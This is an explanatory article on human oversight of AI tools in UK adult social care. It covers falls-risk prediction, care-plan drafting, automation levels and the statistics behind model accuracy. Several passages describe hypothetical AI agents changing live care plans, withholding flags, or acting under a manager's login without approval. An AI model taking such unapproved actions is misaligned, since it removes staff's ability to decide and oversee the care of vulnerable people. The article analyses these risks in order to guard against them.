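# Human-in-the-loop AI in UK social care: software suggests, staff decide

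## Social care, care plans and the AI tools in use

Care providers and councils in the United Kingdom use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate who is likely to fall, notice changes in a person's routine, summarise conversations and draft care records. Guidance on these tools commonly allows the software to make suggestions but requires a member of staff to decide. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, and it means that an AI output does not affect a person's care until a member of staff has considered it and made a decision. What staff have to do depends on their job, the documents they work from and what the software gives them.

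### The care system and its staff

Adult social care is practical, social and emotional support for people who need help with daily life because of disability, illness or old age. It ranges from help with washing and meals to round-the-clock care in a nursing home. Its aim is for people to live as independently as possible, with choice and control, according to *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, a white paper from the Oxford collaboration, whose members include care workers, providers and people who draw on care.

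Companies and charities run most social care services. England has around 18,000 providers working from about 24,000 locations, according to Ainsworth's *Scaling Digital Social Care Records*, a case study of the government's programme to digitise the sector. Councils assess who needs care and commission it (choose and pay providers) for people who qualify for public funding. Many other people pay for their own care. At the end of 2025, councils in England were arranging or providing long-term care for 683,000 people. Computer Weekly's *Quarter of social care staff don't use technology to deliver care* notes that England has no national social care budget and that each council sets its own spending priorities.

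The Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers and inspects providers in England. *Flux and fracture*, a summary of the CQC's yearly report on the state of care, reports that a growing number of small firms offer home care, while large homes hold a growing share of care home beds. The person who reviews an AI output may therefore be a deputy manager in a home with ninety beds or the owner of an agency with six staff.

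Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland each have their own laws and a regulator that inspects services: Care Inspectorate Wales, the Care Inspectorate in Scotland, and the Regulation and Quality Improvement Authority in Northern Ireland. Health and social care trusts in Northern Ireland do the work that councils do elsewhere in the UK. Most published figures on technology in care cover only England.

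The human in the loop might be any of four kinds of staff. A care worker helps people wash, dress, eat, move about and take medicines, writes the daily notes, and usually sees more of the person than other staff do. Care workers need professional registration in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in England. A registered manager runs a service and answers for it to the regulator. A social worker, usually a council employee with a degree and a place on a professional register, assesses what a person needs and arranges support. An occupational therapist, who may work for a council or the NHS, assesses how a person manages everyday tasks and recommends equipment or changes to the home, such as a grab rail or a higher chair. A notice about falls in a care home would normally go to a senior care worker or the manager, and the summary of an assessment conversation would go to the social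 worker who held it.

### The care plan

A care plan is the provider's record of a person's needs, wishes and risks, and of the care staff should give. It has entries on things such as eating, skin, medicines, sleep and communication, and nearly always one on mobility and falls.

For an 86-year-old woman in a care home, that entry might record that she walks with a frame, that a blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy when she stands up, and that she fell twice in the spring, both times on her way to the toilet before breakfast. It might also record that she wants to keep walking to the dining room by herself. The instructions for staff might then be to leave the frame within reach of the bed, offer help to the toilet at six, check her slippers, and watch her on the way to meals without taking her arm.

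The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for health and care services, estimated in its 2013 guideline on falls that 30% of people over 65 and half of those over 80 fall at least once a year. It put the cost to the NHS at more than £2.3 billion a year.

A senior care worker, a nurse or the manager usually makes any changes to the plan, ideally in conversation with the person and, where appropriate, the family. Many homes review each plan every month, and sooner after an event such as a fall, a hospital stay or a new medicine. The next shift then works from the new version, which is why an unreviewed change matters so much. If a line in the plan is wrong, staff who follow it correctly will deliver the wrong care without anyone making a further decision.

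The council's care and support plan is easily confused with the provider's care plan. Under the Care Act 2014, a council in England that must meet a person's needs prepares a care and support plan. It sets out those needs, which of them the council will meet and how, and the personal budget, which is the council's calculation of the cost of meeting them. A social worker or a colleague writes the plan with the person and reviews it from time to time, often once a year. It might provide for fourteen hours of home care a week, including help to move safely around the house. Details such as which side of the bed the person's walking frame should stand on belong in the provider's care plan. Someone who pays for their own care may have a provider's care plan but no council plan.

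### Digital records

Software can only work on digital records. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) describes a digital social care record (DSCR) as software for recording a person's care information in place of paper. Digital Health's *Four in five care providers using digital social care records* also calls these records "electronic care plans", though the same system commonly holds daily notes and incident reports too.

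Providers have adopted DSCRs quickly. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the share of CQC-registered providers with a DSCR rose from 41% in December 2021 to 80% in July 2025. Its *Adult social care provider statistics, England* (2026) put the figure at 83.7% of provider locations in March 2026. In November the department said in a press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), that four in five providers were using the records and that these covered almost 90% of people who draw on care. The share of people is probably higher because the providers without a DSCR tend to be small. Among the 1,085 providers that answered the survey in February and March 2025, 57% of those supporting ten people or fewer had a DSCR, compared with 88% of the largest.

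None of this measures the use of AI, because the survey's lists of care and business technologies did not include it. The nearest category, monitoring equipment with sensors, was the most common care technology, used by 43% of respondents, but it covers simple devices as well as sophisticated ones. Some 27% used no care technology at all. The survey was voluntary, and the Department of Health and Social Care warns against using the results to plan for the whole sector. Its later guidance for providers, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), gives no count either, but says that many providers are at an early stage and have not yet introduced any AI.

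### Four kinds of tool

Falls-risk prediction uses information that staff have already recorded, such as earlier falls, medicines and changes in mobility. A model, which is a program that has learned patterns from many past cases, combines these into a risk score that ranks or estimates how likely a person is to fall within a stated period, such as the next month. When the score crosses a set threshold, the software sends staff a flag. Murray (2025), in *Beyond the buzz*, an article for the care-software company Nourish, describes a model that uses hydration levels and health conditions to help predict the risk. Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for social care in Wales* (2025), from the national body that supports the Welsh care workforce, describes this kind of predictive AI as making informed guesses from past data, so a score can be wrong.

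Some sensors detect movement or sound in a room, and others track heart rate and breathing. The system alerts staff when it detects what looks like a person on the floor or a disturbance at night. The Department of Health and Social Care singles out acoustic monitoring as useful at night because staff who can rely on it do not have to open each bedroom door every few hours and wake the person inside.

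Prediction and detection are easy to confuse because both may reach staff as a message on the same phone. If a fall alarm sounds at night, a care worker can go to the woman's room and see within a minute whether she is on the floor or the alarm was false. Staff cannot check a flag that she is at high risk of falling this month in the same way, because the flag may be sound even if she is sitting comfortably when they look. If she gets through the month without a fall, that could be because staff acted on the flag or because she was never going to fall. Staff therefore need to go to her immediately when an alarm sounds, but a flag is a reason to consider her medicines, eyesight, shoes and what she wants. Some products do both. The department's guidance lists sensors that alert staff when someone's vital signs deteriorate alongside sensors that monitor a person's gait for signs of growing frailty.

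Transcription and summarising tools produce a transcript and a draft write-up of an assessment conversation, which the social worker records with the person's agreement. Councils are interested because social workers have so much paperwork. In a pilot at Swindon Borough Council, according to the Department of Health and Social Care, the average time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5 hours, and the conversation itself fell from 90 minutes to 30. The department presents both as savings. Faster write-ups are a saving if they are as good as before, but whether shorter conversations are depends on what people no longer had time to say, which the press release does not cover.

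Drafting tools write the plan itself. They use generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Given an assessment or a set of notes, such a tool can produce a complete care plan in fluent English within seconds, but the plan sometimes includes false statements that nobody made. The Department of Health and Social Care says there is limited evidence that generative AI can create truly personalised care plans, and tells providers that a member of care staff must review any plan that AI has helped to write. Some care workers told researchers from the Oxford collaboration that they used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, rather than specialist software, for care plans and meeting notes. The researchers found this especially common among those whose first language is not English. Many other care workers said they had not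 started using such tools, mainly because they were unsure of their employer's policy.

### The rule and its source

In the Nourish article of 18 August 2025, Murray wrote that in social care "AI should suggest, not act". The article's example is falls. A prediction should prompt a human review and intervention, and should not automatically change a care plan. Nourish sells software to care providers, and the article is part of its marketing. It offers no study to support the rule and does not explain how staff should carry out a review. A supplier also has reason to like the rule, since a customer whose staff make every decision will find it harder to blame the software for a bad one. The rule may still be right, and the article is modest in places. Murray concedes, for example, that AI has yet to bring social care a return on investment on any large scale.

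Three months earlier, Social Care Wales had already told care staff that a person should always make the final decision, and that they remain responsible for their own work when they use AI. Official guidance in England took longer. In April 2025 the Oxford collaboration noted that the CQC had published nothing clear on the subject. In September 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published its guidance for providers, with the instruction that staff review AI-assisted care plans. In November the Department for Education and the health department jointly published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), the first guidance to cover children's and adults' social care together. It is non-statutory. The principle that a person decides is hard to disagree with but also hard to check. The Nourish wording adds a concrete case, because a manager can find out in an afternoon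 whether software can alter the falls entry in a care plan without a member of staff.

Murray uses "human in the loop" in two senses that also appear in suppliers' material. Early in the article, it means involving people with experience of care in the design of a tool. Later, it means human oversight of every decision. A company can involve these people thoroughly in design and still sell a product that acts by itself.

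Murray says the rule that staff decide guards against over-automation, but he doesn't define the term. It is best taken to mean letting software settle matters that need human judgement. This happens openly if a resident's risk score crosses a threshold and the program rewrites her care plan so that she may no longer walk to the dining room alone. The same change can happen less visibly if the program only proposes it and a manager with thirty other proposals on the screen presses "accept" without opening her record, because the log then shows that a human decided.

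## The difference between suggesting and acting

Software suggests rather than acts if nothing in a person's care changes until a member of staff, who is free and able to decide otherwise, makes the change. Suppose a program proposes that someone walk with an 86-year-old woman to the dining room, and the manager reads the proposal, means to think about it but forgets. If the program only suggests, the woman walks to breakfast by herself the next morning as usual.

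A manager is not free to reject a proposal if head office counts every rejection against her. She is not able to reject it if she has no time to examine it, cannot see what it is based on, or has no button for rejecting it. OneTouch Health's *AI in Social Care* (2026), a guide from a home care software vendor, applies this standard to rotas. It states that a provider does not have human oversight if its coordinators cannot realistically override a scheduling recommendation. UK data protection law has a related test, meaningful human involvement.

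A person's care can change even if their care plan stays the same. AI could add a task to a care worker's phone, shorten a visit or schedule an extra check at two in the morning, so a supplier's promise that AI will never edit a care plan covers only some of the ways AI could change care.

The regulator's position does not define where suggesting ends and acting begins. The first principles for providers in the CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* are that AI can enhance human decision making but not replace it, and that people must oversee it.

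### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were distinguishing between suggesting and acting long before anyone sold AI to care homes. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer lists the options, recommends one, or carries out its recommendation if the person approves. Above that, it acts unless the person stops it in time, acts and reports afterwards, or acts and reports only if asked. At the highest level, the computer decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

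The ten levels mostly concern choosing an action and carrying it out, but a falls tool does much of its work before then. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the woman in the care home, software might collect her falls, medicines and night-time movements and calculate a risk score without anyone's help, while a senior care worker chooses what to do and types any change into the plan. The tool would then be automating almost all of the first two stages and very little of the last two.

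Separating the stages also shows that more automation does not always mean less human control, which a single scale can obscure. A program that reads every daily note overnight automates far more than a paper tally of falls, but the manager still has the same say over the care plan and may make better decisions because she knows more.

Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work as well as taking some of it over, and they wanted designers to judge a system first by its effect on human performance. A senior care worker who used to read through the notes to find out who was unsteady may now wait for flags and read fewer notes, so she still makes the final decision but knows less when she makes it.

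### A ladder for falls risk

The table combines the two schemes into one scale of automation for the falls entry in a care plan. It runs from least to most automated and shows what happens at each level if staff do nothing.

| What the software does | Example | Result if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the data | Lists the woman's two falls, her tablets and her early trips to the toilet | Her care stays the same |
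| Shows a score | Estimates a 40% chance that she will fall in the next month | Her care stays the same |
| Ranks people | Puts her third among 40 residents for a review | Her care stays the same |
| Proposes a measure | Recommends a medicines review, or company on the way to meals | Her care stays the same |
| Drafts the change for approval | Writes a new mobility entry and holds it for the manager | The old entry stays in force |
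| Makes the change unless staff object in time | Schedules the new entry for six o'clock tomorrow evening | The new entry takes effect |
| Makes the change and notifies staff | Replaces the entry and sends the manager a message | The new entry is already in effect |
| Makes the change silently | Replaces the entry without a message | The new entry is in effect and nobody knows |

Software is suggesting when it drafts a change to a care plan and waits for a manager to approve it. If the manager is busy or absent, the person's care stays as it was. Software is acting when the change takes effect without that approval. The distinction doesn't depend on how much work the software does. Drafting a whole new entry for approval may take far more computing than silently changing one line, but only the silent change is acting.

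A chance to veto gives a careful manager on a quiet day the same information and power as a request for approval. The difference matters when she can't review every proposal. Suppose the software proposes changes to ten residents' plans in a week when two staff are off sick, and the manager reaches only eight. If changes go ahead unless she objects, the other two residents get plans that nobody has read. If each change needs her approval, they keep their existing plans, which somebody wrote and, ideally, discussed with them.

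Keeping an old plan has risks too, because it may be out of date and the proposal may be right. If a proposal goes unread, it is better to send a reminder or message the deputy manager, since either one gets a person to look at it.

Suggestions differ in how much thinking they leave to staff. When the software gives only a fall-risk score of 40%, the reviewer still has to work out why the woman might fall and what, if anything, she would accept. A finished paragraph recommending that staff walk with her already includes an answer to both questions, and a reviewer who disagrees has to write something else. The finished paragraph therefore needs a more careful review.

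### Approving a change and watching for mistakes

Engineers sometimes describe a person who must approve each action as "in the loop" and a person who only supervises, and can step in, as "on the loop". Suppliers often call both arrangements human oversight. For a care plan, the difference matters most when the person overlooks a change, because the change takes effect unless the software has to wait for approval.

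Software that suggests changes and software that acts unless stopped leave different records. *Governance and guardrails for AI in care* (Murray, 2026) recommends an audit trail of what information the AI used, what it suggested and what the human decided. If a manager has to approve each change, the trail will contain her decision, even if she made it hastily. If changes go ahead unless she stops them, the trail will usually contain no decision, and an inspector cannot tell whether she agreed, was on leave or never opened the message.

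Watching can work if the supervisor sees the action, understands it and can stop it before it does harm. Those conditions are hard to meet with a care plan because staff use it all day. If the software changes the woman's entry at six in the evening and the manager restores it at nine the next morning, care workers will already have taken her arm at supper and breakfast without anyone having decided that they should. People are also poor at catching rare errors in a system that is usually right, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer despite contrary evidence.

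### Hard cases

It is not always clear whether a product is suggesting or acting. A screen might open with "accept" already ticked beside every proposal, so that pressing "save and continue" puts them all into effect. A member of staff presses the button, but she may only want to reach the next page. The software is acting, because the changes go through unless she notices and objects. If she has to tick each proposal herself, the software is suggesting, although she may still tick without reading. Murray recognises that some of the risk in care software comes from wording and defaults rather than from the model, and advises designers to make it easy to disagree.

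Birdie (2026), a home care software company, describes a stricter design in the launch notice for SmartPlans, its tool for recording and writing up first assessments. SmartPlans drafts answers and links each one to the relevant moment in the transcript. The assessor must actively sign off every answer before finalising the assessment. For high-risk clinical questions, the tool sensibly shows only the relevant quotation instead of suggesting an answer, and the assessor writes the answer.

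Birdie also reports that assessors accept 80% of suggestions unchanged or with minor edits. This could be because the drafts are good or because assessors read them quickly, and we can't tell which from the figure.

Ranked lists cause a different problem. Suppose a home ranks all 40 residents by falls risk and the manager has time to review 20. If she works down from the top, the ranking in effect determines which 20 people get no review. Preet Shergill, associate director of the care provider Peverel Court Care, writes in an article for Health Education England that AI which finds the best job candidates for a person to assess is fundamentally different from AI which makes the hiring decision. That holds for the candidates somebody assesses, but the ranking alone determines the outcome for applicants so far down the list that nobody opens their forms.

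A home can keep the ranking as a suggestion by giving everyone their routine review, whatever their position. The list then affects who is seen first, but the manager still sees the person in fortieth place by the end of the month.

Software that withholds a flag from staff can be acting rather than suggesting, though this is hard to spot because nothing in the person's care appears to change. Murray recommends automatic checks before a human sees anything, including "noise control", which removes duplicates and low-confidence items. Whether this filtering counts as acting depends on what staff would have done without the tool. If a home used to review everyone each month and now reviews only the people whom the software flags, each withheld flag cancels a review. Some filtering is unavoidable, because any threshold leaves somebody just below it. The manager should choose that threshold knowingly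 and be able to open a list of what the software held back.

A home care agency's software might extend a visit from 30 to 45 minutes when a client's risk score rises. The client gets more time, but the next client may have to wait, and someone who pays for her own care may get a larger bill. She may also not want a stranger in her home for longer. The same kind of rule could just as easily shorten visits when scores fall. OneTouch Health opposes this, saying that AI can recommend a well-matched carer but cannot decide that a visit is unnecessary. The company describes a system that gives some groups less because of patterns in past data as "rationing care by algorithm".

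Government Technology's *AI tool can prevent 2,000 hospitalisations daily* describes a tool from Cera, a home care company, that predicts falls and alerts staff. The tool can also automate visit schedules and the creation of care plans. The article does not claim that the predictions alter the schedules. A buyer should ask whether they do, and who approves the resulting schedules.

Automatic changes to a rota can be harmless. According to a November entry in Birdie's *Smarter Care Lab Notes* (2026), a log of new features, when a manager approves a carer's absence, the software now takes that carer off any runs of visits during the period. The visits stay on the rota in a row of unassigned work. The software carries out an obvious consequence of the manager's decision and leaves a person to decide who will cover the visits.

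An alarm from a fall sensor should go to staff immediately, without anyone approving it first, because checking each alarm would leave someone who has fallen on the floor for longer. The alarm only brings a care worker to the door, and the care worker decides what to do. If the same signal also added "must not walk alone" to the care plan, the software would be making a decision that staff could make the next morning.

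### How much automation a step can bear

As with the alarm, it is sometimes right for software to act without staff approval. Whether it can do so safely depends on how easily staff can reverse the action, how much harm a mistake would do, how much time there is, and whether the action involves the person's rights or wishes.

The first three can be put into a rough calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the action is right for the person, *D* the harm of waiting for a human if it is right, and *W* the harm of going ahead if it is wrong. Acting at once does less harm on average when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as

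*p* > *W* / (*D* + *W*).

For a fall alarm, the harm of leaving someone on the floor (*D*) is much greater than the harm of sending a care worker on a wasted walk (*W*). If it is a hundred times greater, calling staff at once is justified even when only slightly more than one alarm in a hundred is real. In practice, a much larger share of alarms must be real, because staff who answer false alarms all night begin to respond more slowly.

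For the care plan, by contrast, a wrong entry would do more harm than a delay. Suppose the woman has a 40% chance of falling in the next thirty days, spread evenly across them. Her chance of falling on any one day is then about 1.7%, and a new entry in her plan would prevent only some of those falls. Waiting a day for the manager therefore adds little risk, unless something has just changed, such as a new medicine that makes her dizzy. A wrong entry could take away her walk to the dining room on every shift until someone notices. The harm may also be hard to reverse, since an older person who stops walking loses strength. If *W* is four times *D*, the new instruction would need a more than 80% chance of being right for her, and a risk score does not measure that chance.

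Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and the calculation is most useful for showing why the same error rate can be tolerable in an alarm but unacceptable in a care plan. Parasuraman and colleagues also included reliability and the consequences of a wrong action among their criteria, but considered them after the effects on human performance.

If a step would restrict the woman's movements, put her under closer watch or go against something she has asked for, a person should decide it with her, even if the change is small and easy to undo. A light that comes on when she gets out of bed can be fully automatic if she has agreed to it. A sensor that alerts staff each time she gets up is just as easy to switch off, but it lets staff know what she does at night, so somebody needs to ask her first.

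### Permissions in software sold in 2026

Earlier tools mostly produced text or a number, which staff had to copy into the record. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through several steps, using other software. *AI Agents in Care Homes* (Toersen, 2026), an article for the software company The Access Group, compares a tool that turns speech into a care note when asked with an agent that, unprompted, detects an overdue care plan review, drafts a summary from recent notes and alerts a senior carer.

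An agent that can use record software can change a record if its account allows it, so "suggest only" has to be a limit on permissions. An agent may have permission to read records, to write drafts in a separate area, or to change the live plan. It needs permission to change the live plan only if the provider wants it to act. An instruction such as "always ask the manager first" is weaker, because the agent may misapply it and could still make the change. The agent also needs its own account. If it uses the manager's login, it has all her permissions, and the log will record its changes under her name.

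The Access Group's own descriptions show how easily the difference between suggesting and acting can become unclear. In May, Toersen listed voice notes and alerts about overdue reviews as available, and software that identifies when a care plan may need updating as emerging. In July, Toersen wrote in *What Responsible Agentic AI Adoption Looks Like for Registered Care Providers* (2026) that agents can carry out actions with minimal human intervention, but also that a professional should review every recommendation before it influences care.

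A month later, *First in Care* published an interview with the company's general manager of care about its new agentic platform (Appleby-Byrne, 2026). In her answers, the platform detects a change in someone's needs and helps update the plan. The summary that follows describes the platform as designed to "act on it: updating plans". Appleby-Byrne insists that the person always makes the decision, and that the company's care planning product makes no clinical risk assessments. These statements would be consistent if the platform drafts an update and waits for a person to approve it. The article leaves out whether it waits, which a care home needs to know before switching the platform on.

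Other functions need the same scrutiny. The Access Group also describes a system that could draft the report after an incident, notify the correct people and track actions to completion. A draft report can wait until a manager checks it, but a message telling a daughter that her mother has fallen cannot be taken back if the software has the wrong resident.

Software without an agent can also go from suggesting to acting. A government marketplace listing for The Access Group's *Access Care Planning* advertises customisable rules that trigger emails and create tasks. If a provider could set such a rule to respond to a risk score, a high score might add hourly night checks to the care workers' task list without anyone approving them. The checks would wake the woman even though the model had only produced a score.

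Log my Care, another supplier, takes the most cautious approach of these suppliers. According to Dixon's *Introducing AI-powered Care Plan Audits*, the company's AI reads each person's active care plan, risk assessments and recent incidents, scores the documents out of 100 and points staff to gaps, but never changes or adds to care records. But staff can rerun the audit after editing a plan and see the score improve, which may tempt them to write plans to raise the score.

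Products that draft text fall between these two. The NHS list of assured record systems includes Qwikify, which produces draft care plans in minutes for staff to personalise. Unique IQ advertises a tool that "co-authors" care plans with the carer, but that term doesn't make clear who saves the final version. Birdie is more specific and tells users that they review and confirm every answer before SmartPlans saves anything. However, it keeps the transcript permanently on the client's record and describes the sign-off only for the answers, so a mistake in the transcript could remain after the assessor has corrected the draft.

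All these accounts come from the companies themselves, so a provider should test the product before relying on them. A manager can set up a fictional resident, enter enough falls to trigger a flag, and leave every message unanswered for a few days. She can then compare the resident's care plan, task list and visits with copies made at the start. If any of them has changed, the software is doing more than suggesting.

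## How falls-risk predictions are made and how often they are wrong

Few people fall in any one week, so most people a weekly falls-risk model flags will probably not fall that week, even if its supplier can truthfully claim high accuracy.

### From visit notes to a flag

The home care company Cera has a model that predicts falls over the next seven days. *Developing and Applying Predictive Models to Identify Patients at Increased Risk* (Heger, Windle and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract by Cera staff, lists the model's inputs as personal details, health conditions, medicines, lifestyle and nine items from a falls checklist. These come from care plans, reports of daily visits and electronic medicines records. Carers can also enter a poor night's sleep or a change in mood on a phone app, according to Digital Health's *Cera launches new Fall Prediction AI with 83% accuracy* (2023).

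Other models use the data already recorded in the setting where they are used. eFalls, a UK model for people aged 65 and over, uses diagnoses and prescriptions from GP records. Norfolk County Council combined data from several systems and used large language models to extract risks and strengths from case notes, according to the Local Government Association's *Proactive prevention in action*. A second model then estimated which residents were most likely to fall. Mistakes can enter at each step. If the language model takes "her sister fell last week" to mean that the resident fell, the second model will use that error in estimating the resident's risk.

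Developers also have to decide what the model should predict. They label each person in old records as having fallen or not, and the model learns to predict that label. *Development and external validation of the eFalls tool* (Archer, Relton and colleagues, 2024) counted only falls and fractures that led to an emergency department visit or a hospital admission within a year. That definition excludes a woman who slips beside her bed and gets up unhurt, though a care home would want to know about her fall.

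Falls are harder to predict over seven days than over a year, because far fewer people fall in that time. But a seven-day prediction is more useful for deciding when to act, since a high yearly risk doesn't show which week a fall is likely.

The model then turns the inputs into a score. With eFalls, a computer works out a weight for each input from past cases and drops inputs that add little, which left 75. For a new person, it adds up the weighted inputs:

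*L* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₇₅*x*₇₅

Each *x* is an input, such as whether the person has dementia. Each *b* is the weight given to that input, and *b*₀ is a starting value. The formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*L*)) converts the total, *L*, into a probability between 0 and 1. Many newer models instead use hundreds of small decision trees. These can pick up combinations of inputs, such as a medicine that is risky only for people with low blood pressure, but staff will find the result harder to trace.

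Finally, somebody sets the threshold for flagging someone. A lower threshold flags more of the people who will fall, but also more of those who won't.

### What "83% accurate" means

At the end of the prediction period, everyone belongs to one of four groups. True positives (*TP*) are people the model flagged who fell, and false positives (*FP*) are people it flagged who did not. False negatives (*FN*) fell without a flag, and true negatives (*TN*) neither fell nor had a flag. The usual measures are fractions of these groups:

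- accuracy = (*TP* + *TN*) / everyone
- recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*), the share of people who fall whom the model flagged
- specificity = *TN* / (*TN* + *FP*), the share of people who do not fall whom the model left unflagged
- precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*), the share of flagged people who fall

Heger and colleagues reported 83% accuracy and 61% recall for Cera's model, but not its precision or the base rate (the share of clients who fell in a week). To see what these figures could mean for staff, assume, for illustration, that an agency has 1,000 clients and 3% of them fall in a given week.

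| | Fall within the week | Do not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 158 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 812 |

Suppose 30 out of 1,000 people fall in a week. With 61% recall, the model flags about 18 of them and misses 12. With 83% accuracy, it makes 830 correct predictions, which cover those 18 people and 812 who are not flagged and do not fall. It also flags 158 people who do not fall. Staff would have 176 people to review, and about 10% of them would fall that week.

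On these numbers, only about 10% of the people flagged by a tool with 83% accuracy will fall, though a reader could easily take the accuracy figure to mean that 83% of them will. A program that never flagged anybody would be 97% accurate, because 970 of the 1,000 people did not fall, but it would be useless.

In March 2025 NHS England's *Nationwide roll out of artificial intelligence tool that predicts falls and viruses* put the accuracy of Cera's tool at 97%. The announcement cites no study and gives no recall, precision or base rate, and no validation of the figure appears to have been published. The tool does flag people, since NHS England also mentions up to 5,000 high-risk alerts a day, but accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well it identifies those who will fall. If 30 people in 1,000 fall, a tool is 97% accurate whether it finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 18 others, or finds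 only three and wrongly flags three. The rise in accuracy from 83% could reflect a better model, a rarer outcome or a different group of clients.

Norfolk's falls prediction model has a reported accuracy of 70%. About a third of people over 65 in the county fall each year, so predicting that none of them will fall in a given year would be right about 67% of the time. This comparison is fair only if the model covers the same group over the same period, and the Local Government Association specifies neither. Without those details and the model's recall (the share of people who fell whom it had flagged), the 70% figure is not enough to judge the model.

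### How the base rate changes precision

Precision depends on who is in the group as well as on the model. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

The table keeps the recall at 61% and the specificity at about 84%, as in the example, and changes only the share of the 1,000 people who fall.

| Share who fall in the period | Flagged and fall | Missed | Flagged and do not fall | Precision | Accuracy if nobody is flagged |
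|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 162 | 4% | 99% |
| 3% | 18 | 12 | 158 | 10% | 97% |
| 10% | 61 | 39 | 147 | 29% | 90% |
| 20% | 122 | 78 | 131 | 48% | 80% |

Some home care clients may fall much more often than the 3% in the example. The Independent reported that 134 people in a pilot of Cera's tool had 29 falls in the fortnight before the pilot began. That is about 11 falls per 100 people per week, though fewer than 11 of every 100 people would have fallen if some fell more than once. Precision in such a group could approach 30%. But the pilot may have chosen people because they were already falling, in which case the agency's other clients would fall less often.

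A real model's recall and specificity would also change between groups, so the table can't predict a particular provider's results. It does show that a tool tested on people who fall often will produce more false flags per fall when an agency uses it for everyone. A provider should therefore ask what share of the people in the supplier's test fell, and over what period.

### Models with published tests

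Accuracy, recall, specificity and precision all depend on where the threshold is. Discrimination and calibration describe the scores themselves.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate people who fall from people who do not. Its usual measure is the c-statistic, also called the area under the curve:

*c* = the probability that a randomly chosen person who fell had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not.

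An area under the curve (AUC) of 0.5 means a model is no better than tossing a coin at telling people who will fall from those who won't, and 1 means it does so perfectly. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 people a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should fall. The simplest check is the ratio of observed to expected falls (O/E), which is the number of people who fell divided by the sum of everyone's predicted probabilities and should be close to 1.

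In its first outside test, the eFalls model ranked people well by risk but greatly overestimated the size of that risk. Archer and colleagues developed it on 660,417 people in Wales and then tested it on 81,685 people in Bradford and Airedale, 2.9% of whom had a fall or fracture that took them to hospital within a year. The c-statistic was 0.82, which is good, but the model predicted more than twice as many falls and fractures as occurred (the ratio of observed to predicted was 0.43). If that error were the same at all scores, a predicted risk of 20% would mean an actual risk of about 9%.

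The researchers then recalibrated the model to fit the Bradford results. This corrected the predicted risks without changing anybody's place in the ranking. They checked the recalibrated model on the same data, so it was bound to fit well.

In a later test, the original formula erred in the opposite direction, predicting too few falls. Chen, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, applied it to 32,410 people aged 18 to 65 who were using mental health and learning disability services at an NHS trust in Wakefield. The c-statistic was 0.777, and there were 1.6 times as many falls as predicted. Some error is unsurprising, since the model was built for a much older group. Still, a care home that buys a model developed elsewhere can't assume that a predicted risk of 40% is accurate until someone has compared the model's scores with the home's own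 falls.

The same check would work for Norfolk, where the council is contacting about 12,080 people whose predicted risk of falling is between 58% and 99%. If those scores are well calibrated, at least 7,000 of these people would fall within the prediction period without extra help.

NICE's *Evidence review D* (2024), a consultation draft on using electronic records to find people at risk of falls, lists the recall and specificity of eFalls in Bradford at several thresholds. Applying these to 1,000 people with the same base rate gives the following numbers.

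| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | Flagged, hospital visit for a fall | Missed | Flagged, no such visit | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 82% | 19 | 10 | 175 | 10% |
| 15% | 45% | 91% | 13 | 16 | 87 | 13% |
| 20% | 30% | 95% | 9 | 20 | 49 | 15% |
| 25% | 19% | 97% | 6 | 23 | 29 | 16% |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 25% removes most of the false flags, but the model then misses 23 of the 29 people. No threshold avoids both problems. The precision figures slightly understate how well eFalls performs, because some people counted as false positives will have fallen without going to hospital, and a review might have helped them too.

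There is less evidence for care homes. NICE's draft describes a 2022 study by Thapa and colleagues in American senior living communities, where 153 of 2,785 residents fell within three months. Their best model flagged 71% of the residents who fell and 15% of those who didn't, compared with 35% and 12% for the homes' existing risk score. Its c-statistic was 0.846, compared with 0.621 for the existing score. With falls this infrequent, about one in five residents flagged by the model would fall. However, the test group had only 350 people, perhaps 19 of whom fell. The reviewers judged the study to be at very serious risk of bias because the researchers seem to have chosen the model's inputs knowing who had fallen.

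Marier and colleagues (2016) ranked residents of 13 Californian nursing homes by predicted risk of falling. Using the standard assessment alone, the tenth of residents with the highest scores accounted for 29% of the falls. Adding electronic records raised this to 32%. A manager who concentrated on that tenth would still miss about two-thirds of the falls.

Falls-risk models are among the better-documented prediction models. Archer and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 72 models for predicting falls among older people living at home. Only three had been tested on a separate population, only seven had any calibration results, and the reviewers rated all 72 at high risk of bias.

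### Errors in the falls data

All these measures rely on the record to show who fell, but some falls are never recorded. Someone who lives alone may fall, get up by herself and tell no one, perhaps because she fears having to move into a care home. A carer might write "bruise on left arm" and never learn the cause.

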